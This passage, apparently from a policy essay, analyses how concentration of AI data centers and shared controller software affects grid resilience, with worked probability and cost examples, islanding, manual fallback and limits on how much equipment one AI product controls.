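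**Model suppliers.** Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says the United States is particularly susceptible to supply disruptions because frontier AI companies and computing are concentrated there, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that data-center disruptions could set off cascading failures in other critical systems.

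If many utilities buy the same controller, one bug can affect all of them, even if they share no cables, staff or owners. Public figures on how many utilities use the same product are scarce. New York's new inventories could provide some if the Commission counts the utilities using each product.

Most current proposals would protect these concentrations rather than reduce them. A report by the advocacy group ARI (2026) recommends designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector, partly because existing rules don't manage risks to the sector as a whole. The designation would bring federal help with security, but just as many utilities would still depend on each supplier.

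### One large site or ten small ones

Suppose a company can build one 3,000-megawatt data center or ten of 300 megawatts, and each site has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. The average loss is the same:

0.01 × 3,000 = 10 × 0.01 × 300 = 30 megawatts

The range of possible losses is very different. The last two rows of the table add a software fault with a 0.1 percent chance of disabling every site that uses the product.

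| Arrangement | Lose at least one site | Lose at least half the capacity | Lose everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One large site | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Ten independent sites | 9.6% | 1 in 41 million | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Ten sites, one software product | 9.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ten sites, two products, five sites each | 9.7% | 0.2% | 1 in a million |

With ten independent sites instead of one large one, a failure somewhere is almost ten times as likely, but losing all of them is practically impossible. If the sites share software, the chance of total loss rises to about 0.1 percent. That is still a tenth of the risk with one large site, but it is 10¹⁷ times the figure calculated for independent sites. Splitting the sites further barely reduces the chance of total loss until someone addresses the shared software.

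A second supplier makes total loss much rarer but doubles the chance of losing half the capacity, because there are now two products that can fail. The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the products' faults are unrelated. If their faults had a correlation of 0.26, the same as between the different model families tested as monitors, the chance of total loss would be about 1 in 3,800.

These numbers are a partial answer to a reviewer's objection in American Scientist (2008) that lower density only moves vulnerability to other places or times. The reviewer is right about the average loss, which doesn't change, but a grid that can easily survive ten separate losses of 300 megawatts may collapse if it loses 3,000 at once.

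### What dispersal costs

Large sites are usually cheaper per unit because they share land, staff and cooling. A big customer may also bring money for the grid. Gordon and Gordon (2026) suggest in *Are Data Centers the Villains in the Battle Over Electricity?* that governments could use such situations to fund critical upgrades.

Whether dispersal is worth the extra cost depends on how fast the harm grows with the size of the failure. Suppose losing 300 megawatts costs $50 million, while losing 3,000 blacks out a region and costs $10 billion. With shared software, the expected yearly costs are roughly:

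one large site: 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

ten small sites: (0.001 × $10 billion) + (0.1 × $50 million) = $15 million

Dispersal would then be worth up to $85 million a year to society. But if the grid can absorb the large loss, so that it costs only ten times as much as the small one, the single site costs $5 million a year and the ten sites cost $5.5 million. PJM's grid absorbed a loss of more than 3,000 megawatts in 2026, so the case for dispersal is stronger on smaller grids, or where the clusters are still growing.

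The company that chooses the site pays little of the cost of a regional blackout, so it has no reason to make this calculation. *Thinking about disaster* (2011) explains that Perrow wanted homeowners in flood zones to buy insurance at a realistic price. A grid operator could similarly charge each large site for the reserves the grid would need if that site suddenly disconnected.

Weaker security at small sites is a more serious objection. A large company can afford a team of security specialists at one site, while a small water utility may have none. CSET's workshop report, *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, lists resource disparities between operators among its findings. If weaker security raised each small site's yearly chance of failure from 1 to 3 percent, the average loss would triple to 90 megawatts, and the chance of at least one failure would be 26 percent.

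Attackers also undermine the assumption that sites fail independently, because someone who finds a way into one site will try it on the others. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026), an industry report, warns that attackers are already using AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers too quickly for traditional defenses to keep up. Panelists quoted in SC Media's *AI driven energy buildout raises cybersecurity supply chain risks* said that small batteries and generators could make the grid more resilient, but could also give attackers more ways in and increase dependence on Chinese parts. Small operators could share a security service, but they could then all lose it at once.

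Finally, coordinating many units adds complexity. Ten sites that negotiate directly have 45 pairs that could interact badly. If they all take instructions from one coordinator, there are only ten links, but the coordinator's failure can affect all ten sites. The best modules therefore need little coordination. Perrow's claim that engineers can test modules separately holds only for these modules, not for controllers that act on the same equipment.

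### Grids that can separate

A grid can get some of the benefits of both connection and separation by staying connected on ordinary days and splitting into islands in an emergency. Connected regions need fewer reserves because they can share them. If ten regions each have independent forecast errors of about 100 megawatts, their combined error is about 316 megawatts (100 × √10), while ten permanently separate grids would need reserves for a total of 1,000 megawatts.

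An island survives only if it can balance itself within seconds of separating:

demand to cut = demand in the island − generation available there

An island with 1,000 megawatts of demand and 700 megawatts of generation has to cut off 300 megawatts of demand at once. A 200-megawatt battery that stores 400 megawatt-hours would reduce the cut to 100 megawatts for two hours. The island also needs equipment that can set its frequency. Many solar plants and batteries can't do this because they follow the grid's frequency.

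When the lines to France disconnected during the Iberian blackout, the rest of Europe kept its power, but Spain and Portugal lost theirs because their grid was already collapsing when it separated. Planned islands need to split off earlier, with supply and demand roughly matched in each. Splitting too readily also does harm, since a false alarm cuts a region off from help it may need. The evidence on whether smaller grids are more reliable is mixed, so I would judge each island by whether it passes a live test of separation.

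Islands also ease the tradeoff between one AI controller that can make the same mistake everywhere and several that can interfere with each other. A utility could use one controller per island, so that no two correct the same overload. Neighboring islands could use controllers from different suppliers, so that they are less likely to make the same mistake. Some interference would remain, because the islands share a frequency and exchange power while they are connected.

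### Keeping the essentials running by hand

After the 2003 blackout, the electrical engineer Sarosh Talukdar and his colleagues argued in *Cascading Failures: Survival vs. Prevention* that nobody can eliminate large cascading failures. They proposed concentrating on keeping essential services running after the grid fails, and pointed out that engineers can verify this kind of solution. A town can switch off the supply to its water pumps for an afternoon and see whether the generators start, whereas no test can show that a cascade will never happen.

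Plans for working without AI should likewise be judged by how much of the job people can do by hand. In the British flight-planning failure of 2023, staff could handle only 7.5 percent of the normal peak. That might be enough for ambulance flights, but not for the holiday schedule. A shared software fault could also require manual crews at all ten sites on the same day, so one traveling crew would not be enough.

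Small operators may benefit most from this approach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, due to finish its main work on December 10, 2026, is looking for ways to protect life-safety services whose operators have little money for cybersecurity. It promotes the idea that effective solutions will often come from outside cybersecurity. One example is a hand-operated valve, which can't be hacked.

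### Limiting how much one controller commands

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI that acts on physical equipment can handle uncertainty its designers could describe statistically, but struggles with cascades and crises beyond its training. The paper recommends bounded autonomy, with four modes of human oversight. Which mode suits a sector depends on the task's complexity, its risk and the severity of the possible consequences.

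A utility could also apply Perrow's idea by limiting how much equipment one AI product controls. A natural limit is the largest sudden loss that the grid is already designed to survive. If that is 1,200 megawatts, one product could run four of the ten 300-megawatt sites, and the utility would need three products for all ten. Retrained versions of one model shouldn't count as different products, because they may share flaws.

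A company with ten 300-megawatt sites can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it at one site first and waiting a week before updating the others. If the update causes trouble within that week, the company loses 300 megawatts instead of 3,000. The delay doesn't protect against a flaw that appears only in a rare storm, because every site will have the update by then.

### Acting before the sites exist

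Perrow's critics doubted that anyone would carry out his plan. In *Risky business*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Lewis Branscomb pointed out that companies concentrate to gain economies of scale, and that Perrow's remedy needs strong regulation from the same governments Perrow expected to fail. Branscomb put more hope in building trust between government and industry. His objection is a good one, but governments do sometimes act. Stockton reports that in 2007 both houses of Congress voted to let states set stricter safety rules than the federal ones, despite the chemical industry's initial opposition.

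In their December 2026 recommendations for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues urge federal and state governments and companies to apply established practices for reducing the risks of new technology to AI in critical infrastructure now, before reversing course becomes difficult and prohibitively expensive. The recommendations also address nongovernmental bodies. Pendleton and colleagues argue that the AI build-out has enough momentum, with hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment expected, to bear the cost of making it more resilient.

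The argument about timing is strongest for location, because a 3,000-megawatt site and its power lines will stay in place for decades, while a utility can replace a software supplier in a few years. If PJM adds 30 gigawatts of large computing sites by 2030, companies and regulators can still decide where to put three-quarters of the total.
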